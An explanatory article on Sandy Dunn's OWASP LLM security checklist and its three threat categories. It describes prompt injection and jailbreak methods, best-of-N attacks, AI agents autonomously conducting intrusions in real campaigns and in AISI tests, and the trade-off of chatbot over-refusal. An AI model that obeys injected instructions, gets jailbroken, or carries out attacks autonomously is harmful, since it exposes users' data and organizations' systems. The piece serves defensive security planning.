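# Sandy Dunn's classification of generative AI threats for security leaders

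## Sandy Dunn, the OWASP checklist and its threat categories

Sandy Dunn is a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organization's security, and the lead author of OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024). OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer body that publishes free security guidance. It is not a standards body, and following its guidance is optional. The checklist is a free guide for organizations that want to use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce human-like text in response to a prompt. LLMs are a type of generative AI, which creates new content such as text, images or voices.

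Dunn and her co-authors wrote for executives and for legal, privacy and compliance leaders as well as security teams. They distinguish between attackers who use AI, threats to the LLM applications that an organization runs itself, and shadow AI, meaning AI tools or features used at work without the organization's approval. They also describe five deployment types, or ways to obtain and run a model, from public tools to a model trained on private data.

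Dunn came to security from computer sales. In Alice's *AI in Healthcare*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2026, she recalls a Micron PC customer who phoned to order a laptop and ended up telling her about Carnivore, a government system for capturing network traffic. Around 2001 HP hired her to do competitive intelligence, the study of rival products, for its multifunction printers. She began to wonder whether a company that ships such devices should care about their security, and taught herself from podcasts and free scanning tools. In ITSPmagazine's *OWASP LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist*, a podcast from the time of the checklist's first public draft, she says it was amazing that HP did not fire her for some of what she did while learning.

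She later became CISO of Blue Cross of Idaho, which Boise State University's *What if technology isn't your business?* describes as one of the state's largest health insurers, and taught cybersecurity at the university in the evenings. *Cybersecurity Vet Sandy Dunn Joins BreachQuest as CIO and CSO* (Martin, 2022) reports that she then moved to a security company. After that she worked as a consultant, then as CISO at the startups Quark IQ and SPLX, which sells automated security testing for AI systems. As of summer 2026 she is CISO of Knowtion Health. She has spent most of this career defending organizations rather than building models, which partly explains the kind of document she wrote.

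### Why Dunn began the checklist

Vendors had promised Dunn AI for years and delivered little, so she waited about thirty days after the release of ChatGPT before she opened an account. After using it, she wanted to know what the threats were, so she joined the online meetings of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a project led by Steve Wilson that lists the main security weaknesses of software built on LLMs. (Alice's note on its guest can be read as crediting Dunn with the Top 10 itself, but in both interviews she says she joined a project Wilson was already running.) For a long time she mostly listened. The other members kept describing things that could go wrong, and as a CISO she wanted to know what she should do about them. Wilson told her to set up a sub-project.

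She began work in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*. In conversations with other security chiefs, she had found two extremes. Some planned to block LLMs altogether, while others were connecting them to everything, including email and financial accounts, just as the first reports of prompt injection were coming out. Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's, so an attacker can reach a mailbox through an LLM that has access to it.

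She argued that blocking probably does not work, because there are too many plugins and rival chatbots for a filter to catch. Where it does work, she said, it leaves defenders worse equipped than attackers, who are under no such ban. She compared it to sending a team out with a pitchfork against guns. She gave no figures for either claim in the podcast. The first is easier to check, since an organization can look for AI traffic on its own network, while the second depends on how much defenders gain from LLMs, which is less obvious.

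Instead of either extreme, she wanted a plan that starts from a business case. She told ITSPmagazine that putting an LLM into a disordered organization was like throwing dynamite into a dysfunctional bicycle factory and hoping for more efficiency. A company that does not know where its data is should find out before it adds a model. She also hoped that security teams would use the excitement about AI to get older work done, such as a proper inventory of the software they run, so the checklist points to many other OWASP resources.

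Dunn's statements about how much generative AI changes security are in some tension. She told Infosecurity Magazine that generative AI requires "a completely different mindset" to protect an organization. Yet she and her co-authors write in the checklist that long-established practices are still the best way to find and fix security problems, and in 2026 she told Alice that what security people fear has not changed much, only "the speed and the blast radius". These statements are compatible if mainly the technology is new. Dunn considers prompt injection unsolvable until these systems are redesigned, which is a new kind of problem. It makes the old advice to limit what a system can access, so that a successful attack does little damage, even more important.

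### From the draft to version 1.1

The checklist's revision history begins with a draft by Dunn alone, dated November 1, 2023. A public draft, version 0.5, followed on December 6, and version 1.0 came out on February 19, 2024. OWASP dates its page for version 1.1 to May 7, 2024, and that version is still on its site in late 2026.

The public draft had eight areas, each with its own boxes to tick:

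- adversarial risk
- an inventory of AI assets
- training
- business cases
- governance
- legal matters
- regulation
- the use or implementation of LLMs

Version 1.0 of the checklist covers thirteen areas, five of them new. One is threat modeling, a repeatable way to work out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. It grew from two lines under adversarial risk in the draft to seven questions in version 1.0. Another is red teaming, in which testers attack the organization's own system to find its weaknesses. The other three are continuous testing over a model's life, the documents in which developers describe a model and its risks, and retrieval-augmented generation, which lets an LLM look up documents before it answers. Dunn's first draft had more on law and regulation, but the team found it too centered on the United States and kept that part general.

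The important change for the classification is in a short passage on strategy. In the draft, a single sentence lists the immediate LLM threats as online tools, browser plugins, third-party applications, the extended attack surface, and the ways attackers can use LLMs. (An attack surface is all the points at which a system can be attacked.) That sentence mixes employees' actions, a property of the organization's systems, and outsiders' actions, without showing that they call for different responses.

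Version 1.0 has two separate paragraphs instead. The first describes attackers as "the most immediate and harmful threat" to enterprises, people and government agencies, because their motives range from money to espionage and AI makes them faster and more sophisticated. The second describes shadow AI as the most pressing threat without an adversary "for many organizations". It covers unapproved online tools, unsafe browser plugins, and approved software that bypasses the usual review by adding LLM features in an update. Dunn and the team offer no data for either ranking. Both are practitioners' judgments, made about fifteen months after ChatGPT appeared.

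Version 1.1 changed little of this, but it added the credit "sdunn" to the captions of the figures on types of AI threats, deployment strategy and deployment types. The credit makes Dunn the source of the classification's visual form as well as the lead author of the text.

### Two questions that sort the threats

The checklist's "LLM Threat Categories" section consists of one figure and no prose, so the written definitions have to come from the pages around it. The threats described there can be divided by whether there is an adversary, meaning a person or group that intends to harm the organization, and, if so, whether AI is the weapon or the target. This division is an interpretation of the checklist, not its own wording.

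| Category | Adversary? | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who use AI | Yes | Weapon | A criminal clones an employee's voice to get through a password reset that relies on voice recognition |
| Threats to the organization's own LLM applications | Yes | Target | A visitor types text that makes a support chatbot reveal other customers' data |
| Shadow AI | No | Neither: the tool is a way for data to get out | An employee pastes a confidential contract into an unapproved chatbot |

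The grid is useful because its rows call for different remedies. A company that has never bought an AI product still faces cloned-voice calls, because the criminal supplies the AI. Banning LLMs removes the support chatbot and the attacks on it, but does not stop those calls. A ban may also make shadow AI worse, if Dunn is right that employees get around it. Teaching staff to recognize a fake call will not stop a chatbot from following a malicious prompt.

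*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the research team at the security company Sophos, likewise separates attacks that use AI from attacks that target it. It covers only attacks, while Dunn also includes unintended harm, which a CISO has to answer for as well.

The grid and the checklist do not match perfectly. Under "adversarial risk", Dunn and the team include competitors as well as attackers, and the first item in that area is to study how competitors are investing in AI. But a competitor with a better chatbot may take a company's customers without attacking anything. Shadow AI is also not the only threat without an adversary. An approved chatbot that gives a customer false information does harm even though no one has attacked it and no employee has broken the rules. The checklist discusses such errors, usually called hallucinations, among the general difficulties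 of LLMs. Calling shadow AI the "most pressing" threat of its kind leaves room for hallucinations, but they have no category of their own.

One of the seven threat-modeling questions is about misuse by authorized users. An employee who uploads a customer list to a chatbot is engaging in shadow AI if the goal is to save an hour's work, but is an adversary if the goal is to sell the list. The network logs might look identical in both cases, so a security team sometimes cannot answer the first question of the grid until it has investigated.

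Some of this untidiness follows from the checklist's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which comes from ISO 31000, the risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization. This definition includes any uncertainty that affects an organization's goals, whether or not an attacker is involved, so the checklist covers legal, regulatory, financial, reputational, safety and competitive risks as well as adversarial ones. It even treats the decision not to use LLMs as a threat, since a company may fall behind its competitors or look outdated to its customers. The broad definition makes sense for a board that has to weigh all these risks together, but for a security team it means that the three threat categories are only part of what the checklist covers.

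### Mapping an LLM strategy to ATT&CK and ATLAS

The checklist recommends mapping the organization's LLM strategy to two public catalogs from the MITRE Corporation, because a threat's category alone does not show whether a team already has a defense against it. ATT&CK records observed attacker behavior and groups attackers' techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, from scouting the victim to stealing data or doing damage. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) follows the same design for attacks on machine-learning systems, and draws on demonstrations and academic research as well as real cases.

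The mapping is meant to find gaps in existing security controls. Suppose a retailer plans a chatbot that looks up orders in a database through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The security team lists the techniques from both catalogs that could apply and notes the existing control for each. It will probably find controls for stolen passwords and badly protected APIs, because the retailer has defended its website for years, but it may well find none for prompt injection. Techniques without a control require new work, and existing procedures can cover the rest of the project.

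The two catalogs match two rows of the grid fairly well. ATT&CK covers phishing, including phishing emails written with AI, and ATLAS covers attacks on the model itself. Shadow AI fits neither, because both MITRE catalogs describe the tactics of adversaries, and shadow AI comes from employees trying to save time. For this category the checklist relies on ordinary administrative measures, chiefly an inventory of the AI in use, training, and a published table of which tools employees may use.

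A mapping also goes out of date. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has extended its coverage of LLMs and of AI agents, which are LLM systems that can act through tools or accounts as well as produce text. An organization that did its mapping in 2024 would now find entries it never considered. The checklist has not been updated since version 1.1, but it refers readers to ATLAS, which they can use to keep up.

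### Too many boxes and no order

Soon after version 1.0 of the checklist came out, ReversingLabs, a software security company, asked several specialists about it. Shing-hon Lau, a senior AI security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, thought a checklist useful for making sure that a team overlooks nothing obvious. But Lau said the items "differ dramatically in scale" and that many are hard or impossible to act on. As an example, Lau noted that the checklist lists establishing a good culture alongside checking whether particular AI rules apply. A lawyer might finish the rules check in a week, but establishing a good culture has no clear end point, so a team can't honestly mark it complete.

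Chris Hughes, president of the digital services company Aquia, expected organizations to differ in what they should do first, depending on their industry, the sensitivity of their data, their regulators and their appetite for risk. Many items on the checklist also need time from lawyers and compliance staff, who may not understand the technology. Chris Romeo, who runs the threat-modeling company Devici, thought the blunt threat-modeling questions were easy to skip and that a short story would work better, such as one in which an attacker uses generative AI to tailor a phishing message to one person, who is then more likely to click the link.

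Dunn and the team had been open about the document's limits. They describe it as support for an initial LLM strategy, call it "not exhaustive", and tell organizations to go beyond it where their own use or jurisdiction requires. That fairly answers complaints that something is missing, but it does little to answer Lau and Hughes, whose complaint was closer to the opposite. A beginner with thirteen areas to cover needs to know what order to work in more than an expert does.

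Dunn's own remarks show how hard it is to settle the checklist's order. She told ITSPmagazine that the business case comes first, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the first thing to address is how fast attackers can use these tools. Version 1.0 lists adversarial risk first and business cases fifth. A company about to buy an LLM should begin with the business case, and one with no such plans should begin with adversarial risk, but readers of the checklist have to work that out for themselves.

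Her later project, OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0*, deals with priorities more directly. It is a spreadsheet template that combines threats, vulnerabilities, defenses and mitigations in one dashboard, so that a security team can decide what to work on first and revisit the decision as things change. OWASP's training page for COMPASS (Dunn, 2025, *Introduction*) names her as "CISO & COMPASS Lead", and SC Media's *Sandy Dunn* lists her as creator and project lead of both COMPASS and the checklist. OWASP published the accompanying manual, *Threat Defense COMPASS RunBook*, in September 2025.

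COMPASS sorts threats a little differently from the checklist. OWASP says it covers external adversaries who use AI tools, internal deployments such as Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and proposed generative AI or agent projects. Like the checklist, it puts outside attackers who use AI in a separate category, but it divides the organization's own AI into deployed systems and proposed ones. This division suits a team that has to decide what to work on next month. OWASP does not mention shadow AI in its short description. A team that wants to rank it with the other threats has to find the unapproved tools first, and the checklist's inventory is still the place to start.

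## Attackers who use AI

This category covers people who use AI to attack an organization, whether or not the organization uses AI. Most of their methods are old, and AI makes them faster, cheaper or more convincing. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

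OWASP's checklist gives examples of four ways attackers can use AI. They can write phishing messages, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, and tailor them to each recipient. They can fake a colleague's voice or face (a deepfake). They can write new malware, perhaps using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. They can also get help breaking into networks.

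The malware example was partly a forecast. Dunn and the team wrote in February 2024 that attackers could produce such malware "effortlessly". More than two years later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed an attacker had developed with AI.

### How much of the attack the AI conducts

Dunn puts all of these attackers in one category. Sophos divides them further, by how much of the work the AI does.

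| Sophos's term | Who does the work | Example | What changes for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | A person uses a script, website or message that AI produced | A scammer sends a phishing message that a chatbot drafted | More attacks and more variants, but existing detection still applies |
| AI-augmented | A person or a piece of malware calls on AI during the attack | LameHug, malware that asked an online model for its next commands | Commands differ from victim to victim, so traffic to AI services may be the best clue |
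| AI-orchestrated | AI carries out the steps toward a goal that a person sets | An agent scans a company's servers, breaks into one and moves on to others | Much less time between the first scan and the break-in |

The division is useful because the same example from Dunn can fall at different levels. A mail filter may catch a phishing message whoever wrote it, but it can't stop a cloned voice on a live call, which Sophos counts as AI-augmented. LameHug shows why the middle level needs its own defenses. The malware did not contain its commands, so defenders could learn little about what it would do by examining the file. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked its use against Ukrainian government targets, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28.

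### Dunn's asymmetry argument

Dunn told Infosecurity Magazine that AI brings "asymmetrical warfare". She argues that AI gives attackers an advantage because the attack surface is broad and complex, and attackers can quickly use AI tools to speed up their attacks. She therefore considers their speed the first thing to address.

A broad attack surface was a problem long before LLMs, because an intruder needs only one unsecured server, account or supplier connection to get in. AI makes these openings easier to find. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes an NCSC warning that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A broad attack surface is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, but a company can reduce it, for instance by closing unused accounts.

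The evidence on how quickly attackers adopt AI is more mixed. Dunn said in early 2024 that the acceleration was already visible. But in September 2026 Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though attackers had been using it for years. Many of these attacks used agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI agent run hacking tools. Developers had originally built the frameworks for security testers, and cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models had helped them spread.

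One reply to Dunn is that defenders can use the same tools, and many do. Google uses one AI agent to find flaws in software and another to fix them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for misconfigurations, and found and fixed several real issues. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

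Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders still cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's exploit either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal, and a failure does the attacker little harm. Success in defense is harder to measure. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business as thoroughly as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

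This seems right for a company that runs other people's software, but less so for the company that writes it. A developer who searches code for flaws before release gets almost as clear a signal as an attacker, and can test a fix without disturbing any customers. The customers then have to install the patch on live systems, where they face the problem Chismon describes. Dunn was writing mainly for the customers, so the asymmetry holds for most of her readers, at least for now. The NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, although Chismon says nobody has yet made autonomous defense safe enough to rely on.

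It is less clear that speed should come first. A company can't slow its attackers down, so it can only fix its own weaknesses sooner. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses behind the recent attacks were new, and that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. So for most organizations, responding to faster attacks means doing the usual patching and cleanup in days instead of months.

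### What the checklist asks for

Under adversarial risk, Dunn and the team ask organizations to check whether their existing controls still work, such as password resets that rely on voice recognition. If a help desk resets a password once its software has matched the caller's voice to a stored sample, a criminal can clone an executive's voice from a recorded conference talk, phone the help desk and get into the executive's account. The help desk could defeat this attack by calling the executive back on a number already on file. Elsewhere, the checklist includes captchas among the controls to recheck. Identity checks at banks probably belong there too, since Sophos found a criminal forum post describing how to get past such checks with deepfakes.

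The checklist also calls for updating the incident response plan and its playbooks, which give step-by-step instructions for particular kinds of incident, but it does not specify what should change. Sensible additions would be a way for staff to verify a video call from the finance chief and the name of someone who can freeze a payment if the call was fake.

Two of the seven threat-modeling questions also belong to this category. One is about attacks on customers, for example by someone who uses AI to impersonate the company. The other is "How will attackers accelerate exploit attacks against the organization, employees, executives, or users?"

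Chris Romeo thought questions like this one were too easy to skip. A busy team could answer "faster" and move on. For ReversingLabs, he rewrote the question as the story of a personalized phishing message. The story has an attacker, a method and a victim, so a team can discuss whether to stop the attack at the mail filter, at the click, or at the login page behind the link.

But a story covers only the attack it describes. A team that worked from Romeo's story alone might never consider the help desk and its voice recognition. It would probably be best to keep the question and have the team answer it with several stories, including one about customers.

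### Phishing and the word "exponentially"

In the same item, the checklist states that LLM-assisted spear phishing, which targets particular people, is now "exponentially more effective", but it gives no figure or source. Dunn and the team probably meant "much more effective", since a click rate cannot grow exponentially for long before it reaches 100%. If one person in ten clicks on an ordinary message, even a perfect message is only ten times as effective. To test whether AI makes spear phishing much more effective, researchers would have to send AI-written messages to some randomly chosen employees and human-written ones to others, and compare the shares who click.

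Even that experiment would measure only part of the effect, since attackers may gain more from volume than from persuasion. Suppose a criminal who could write 100 tailored messages a week by hand can now send 10,000 that are no more convincing, and one recipient in twenty still clicks. Clicks rise from 5 a week to 500.

Reports of actual misuse support the word "targeted" better than "exponentially". Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers ask models for large companies' outside partners and for the staff hierarchies of their finance, security and human resources departments. With that information, attackers can write to the people whose access is most valuable. One attacker wanted the exact make and model of a target's computer, and asked for photos of the target using it. Google did not measure how often such messages work.

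Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has measured how often attackers ask for this kind of help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found 8.6% less phishing in the second half of its study year than in the first. The study counted attackers' use of Claude, not victims' clicks, so the drop doesn't mean that AI phishing had stopped working. It does suggest that attackers' use of AI was growing elsewhere.

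### What attackers have done with AI

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalog, producing 13,873 observations. Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

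The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This rise is hard to interpret because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, and the researchers say that better detection may have contributed to it. The score measures how worrying the misuse is, so an attacker with no known victim can still be rated medium risk or higher.

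One attacker, the Chinese state-sponsored campaign GTG-1002, scored the full 100. It targeted about thirty government and infrastructure organizations and used 30 ATT&CK techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the agent carry out one stage of the attack after another largely by itself. ATT&CK had no entry for that kind of autonomy, so a company that mapped its defenses to the catalog, as the checklist recommends, would have missed the most dangerous part of the attack.

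Google's reports also describe AI taking a more active part in attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware, already used in real operations, that relies on AI to change its behavior as it runs. The May 2026 report covers PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Google Gemini model and then performs the taps and swipes the model returns. But according to the same report, attackers mostly use LLMs as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

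The zero-day exploit in that report came from criminals who planned to use it on a mass scale. It let someone with a valid password get past the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. The analysts are highly confident that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. The analysts have a better argument that AI helped find it, which is that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic. LLMs are good at noticing such contradictions, and conventional scanners tend to miss them.

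AI companies mostly see misuse of their own products. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer has no account to ban, so the companies' reports probably miss a lot.

### What models can do in a test

Records of misuse show what attackers have tried, often with models that refuse some requests. AISI has tested how far models can get without those refusals. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, and on December 1 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in.

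Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's administrator. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two successful models ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier simulations.

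The test conditions limit what follows from this. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked the latest security patches.
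- A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without breaking through the outer ones first.

The lack of a response team is probably the most important of these. The NCSC says that current agentic frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so an alert team might well have noticed an intruder at some point in fifteen hours. The router error offers only limited reassurance, because real networks have misconfigurations too, and many are easier to break into than Zero Energy.

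Both Astra models took over the research section in every completed run, but few of the accounts that Anthropic banned used Claude to move through a network. Safeguards, weaker models and attackers' habits could each explain part of this wide gap. A CISO should plan for the gap to narrow, but should not treat the test as a count of attacks already happening.

### Competitors as adversaries

The checklist's item on how competitors invest in AI is sound business advice, but it is an odd fit for adversarial risk. A security team cannot defend against a rival's cheaper service, and ATT&CK lists no technique for it. The item would fit better under business cases, where a company decides whether an AI project is worth the money. Dunn's years of studying rival products at HP may partly explain its placement.

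Some competitors do attack, and one that uses an LLM to write phishing messages to a company's engineers belongs in this category with any other attacker. Sophos also describes model extraction, in which someone repeatedly queries a company's model to build an approximate copy. A competitor has an obvious motive to do this, since it would get the benefit of the training without paying for it. But the target is the company's model, so model extraction belongs with the threats to an organization's own LLM applications.

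## Threats to an organization's own LLM applications

This category covers threats to LLM applications that an organization builds or buys, such as a support chatbot or an assistant that searches company files. Someone may attack the application, or it may fail on its own. Four of the seven threat-modeling questions in OWASP's checklist belong here. These questions cover whether the business can neutralize malicious inputs, secure the LLM's connections to other systems, keep intruders away from private models and data, and filter out harmful content.

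### Commands and data in the same text

The checklist's central technical claim is that an LLM's control and data planes "cannot be strictly isolated". The control plane carries instructions, and the data plane carries the material those instructions apply to.

Dunn explained the problem to ITSPmagazine by contrasting an LLM with a database. Suppose a shop's staff can look up customers by surname. If the programmer pastes whatever the user types directly into a database command, a user can type database code into the surname box and get the database to run it. Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command in advance with a blank for the surname, and the database treats anything entered there only as a surname. If someone types "delete all customers", the database searches for a customer with that surname.

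An LLM receives the operator's instructions, the customer's question and any documents the application has looked up as one sequence of text, and bases its reply on all of it. Developers can label the parts and train the model to put the operator first, but this only makes the model likely to obey the operator. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. For example, if a shop's chatbot reads a product review containing an instruction to recommend a rival shop, the model cannot reliably distinguish that text, which it should summarize, from an instruction it should follow.

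In ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, a podcast with Dunn and the security consultant Rock Lambros, Dunn distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. She describes prompt injection as an attack on the user, in which an outsider gets text into the user's conversation to request, for example, the user's private information. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to break its rules, perhaps by claiming that a forbidden request is for a play. The distinction helps a team identify whom it is protecting, although Lambros points out that attackers often use prompt injection to jailbreak a model.

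### Tests that pass by luck

LLMs are also nondeterministic, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Dunn said in the 2025 conversation that a passed test used to be conclusive, but now it may only mean the tester "didn't hit the right button this time".

If a malicious prompt works on 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of catching the problem. An attacker can keep trying until the prompt works. Lambros mentioned research by Anthropic on this approach, known as best-of-N jailbreaking, and called its success rates staggering, though he did not have the figures to hand. Dunn added that any change to the model or its data can make a previously failed attack work, so even a long run of passed tests is reliable only until the next change.

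Hallucinations can occur without an attacker. The checklist attributes them to gaps and flaws in the training data and to semantic search, which matches meanings instead of exact words. The second explanation is misleading because an LLM on its own generates likely text, which can be false, and does not search for an answer.

Models also misread harmless instructions. Dunn once gave an LLM a glossary of about 70 terms and asked it to remove the duplicates. It treated similar terms as duplicates and cut the list to 10. She noticed the error, but a program that passed the output straight to a website would have published the shortened list.

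### The chatbot and the wizard poem

In her first conversation with ITSPmagazine, Dunn gave an example of misuse involving a New York chatbot that answers questions about running a business. A man asked it about his small business and then asked for a poem about a wizard, and it answered both requests. Dunn called this relatively harmless, but also "resource abuse", because every answer costs money, in this case paid by the taxpayer. One poem costs almost nothing, but at one cent each, a script that requested a million of them would cost the city $10,000.

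The city could tell the chatbot to refuse anything that isn't about business, but it may then also refuse a bookshop owner who asks about a permit for a poetry night. Even an accurate filter can do more harm than good when abuse is rare. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 genuine questions a month and 100 off-topic requests, such as requests for poems. A filter that stops 95% of the off-topic requests but wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine questions would block 95 off-topic requests and 200 genuine questions each month.

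Dunn raised this trade-off when she asked how useful an application remains once an organization has surrounded it with guardrails. She had seen ChatGPT refuse requests in which she could see no harm. The right balance depends on what the application can access. If one bad request in a hundred could expose tax records, turning away 200 people might be worth it. For a chatbot that only repeats public information, capping the number and length of answers would control the cost without anyone having to decide what counts as a business question.

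### What the checklist asks for

Most of the checklist's controls for LLM applications come from ordinary software security. For the retailer's chatbot that looks up orders, the team first marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the chatbot and the order database. It then applies least privilege, giving each part only the access it needs. An attacker who tricks a chatbot with full access to the database can see every customer's orders, but if the chatbot searches with the logged-in customer's permissions, the attacker sees only their own.

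The checklist also sets a stricter rule that models should use only data the least privileged user of the system may see. Under this rule, an assistant that serves both interns and payroll staff could not use salary data. This is safe, but many companies would find it too limiting. They could instead keep salaries out of the model's training data and have the application look them up under each user's permissions, as the retailer does with orders.

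The team should also check what goes into the model and what comes out. For instance, the retailer's website should not run code from a chatbot's answer. Suppliers should provide outside audits, attack tests and code reviews at the start and regularly afterward. Logs have to be secure because an intruder who can edit them can hide what happened. The checklist calls for testing throughout the model's life and makes red teaming standard practice, but warns that red teaming alone will not find every harm.

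Its yes-or-no question about whether the business can "detect and neutralize" malicious inputs is less helpful, because with any LLM the business can do this for only some of them. A team would learn more by asking what an attacker could reach after getting past the filter.

### The 2026 Top 10

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications has moved toward that second question. Its third edition came out in August 2026, and Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names Steve Wilson and Lambros as its leaders. The risks below follow the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the examples are hypothetical.

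| Rank | Risk | Example in a retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A line in a product review makes the chatbot recommend a rival |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The chatbot gives one customer another's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The chatbot only needs to read orders, but it can also cancel them, and cancels one by mistake |
| 4 | Supply chain | A software library from an outside supplier contains malicious code |
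| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false product facts in the training data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | A script sends a million questions overnight, and the retailer pays for the answers |
| 7 | Misinformation | The chatbot invents a 90-day return policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A customer gets the chatbot to print its private instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that the chatbot searches mixes up two sellers' private documents |
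| 10 | Improper output handling | The website runs code from the chatbot's answer |

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the ranking and 6,639 recorded incidents for the rest. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom and prompt injection near the top, but the order was reversed in the incident record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams' strong efforts to stop prompt injection, which mean that few successful attacks reach a public database.

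That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have easier ways in. Public databases are also an imperfect guide, because a company that finds a prompt injection in its own chatbot has little reason to publish it. The mismatch over misinformation is harder to explain away, and suggests that security specialists pay too little attention to failures that involve no attacker, a weakness also found in the checklist's threat categories.

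OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is that developers should assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and should limit what the model may do and where its output may go. This advice is sound whichever ranking is right. The same limits help prevent accidental errors, such as a chatbot issuing a refund by mistake.

### Old practices and a "completely different mindset"

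The checklist names prompt injection, insecure plugins and remote code execution (running an attacker's code on the victim's machine) as threats to an organization's own LLM applications, and says that existing best practices are the best way to solve them. Of the checklist's advice, this is the hardest to reconcile with Dunn's call, in comments to Infosecurity Magazine, for "a completely different mindset".

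Established security practices can largely solve the problems of insecure plugins and remote code execution. A plugin that doesn't check who is using it, for example, has an ordinary bug that developers know how to fix. Dunn gave another reason to trust these practices in a 2025 conversation with ITSPmagazine. She said that AI specialists had long worked apart from security staff, and that many weaknesses in their systems came from poor control of suppliers' code and missing login and permission checks. However, the same practices can only limit the damage from prompt injection, which Dunn considers unsolvable for now.

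In the same conversation, Dunn made the best case for a new mindset, arguing that organizations have to accept a broader threshold for risk because they can no longer check everything and know that they are secure. A security chief used to closing a problem once the retest passes now has to decide how often a chatbot may fail and how much damage each failure may do.

"Completely" still seems too strong. Network defenders have long planned for firewall failures and leaked passwords, and Dunn conceded that the old model was never strictly pass-or-fail. The change is probably greatest for software testers, whose job was to show that a fix worked.

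So the controls can stay much the same, as long as teams expect less certainty from them. When OWASP (2026) announced the new list, Wilson similarly called for enforceable controls around AI that will sometimes fail or be fooled. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that such controls, including least privilege, spending limits and human approval for irreversible actions, have existed for twenty years, but that few companies have a good inventory of the AI components that need them. Mend.io sells tools for making such an inventory, so it has an interest in saying this, but the checklist also calls for one.

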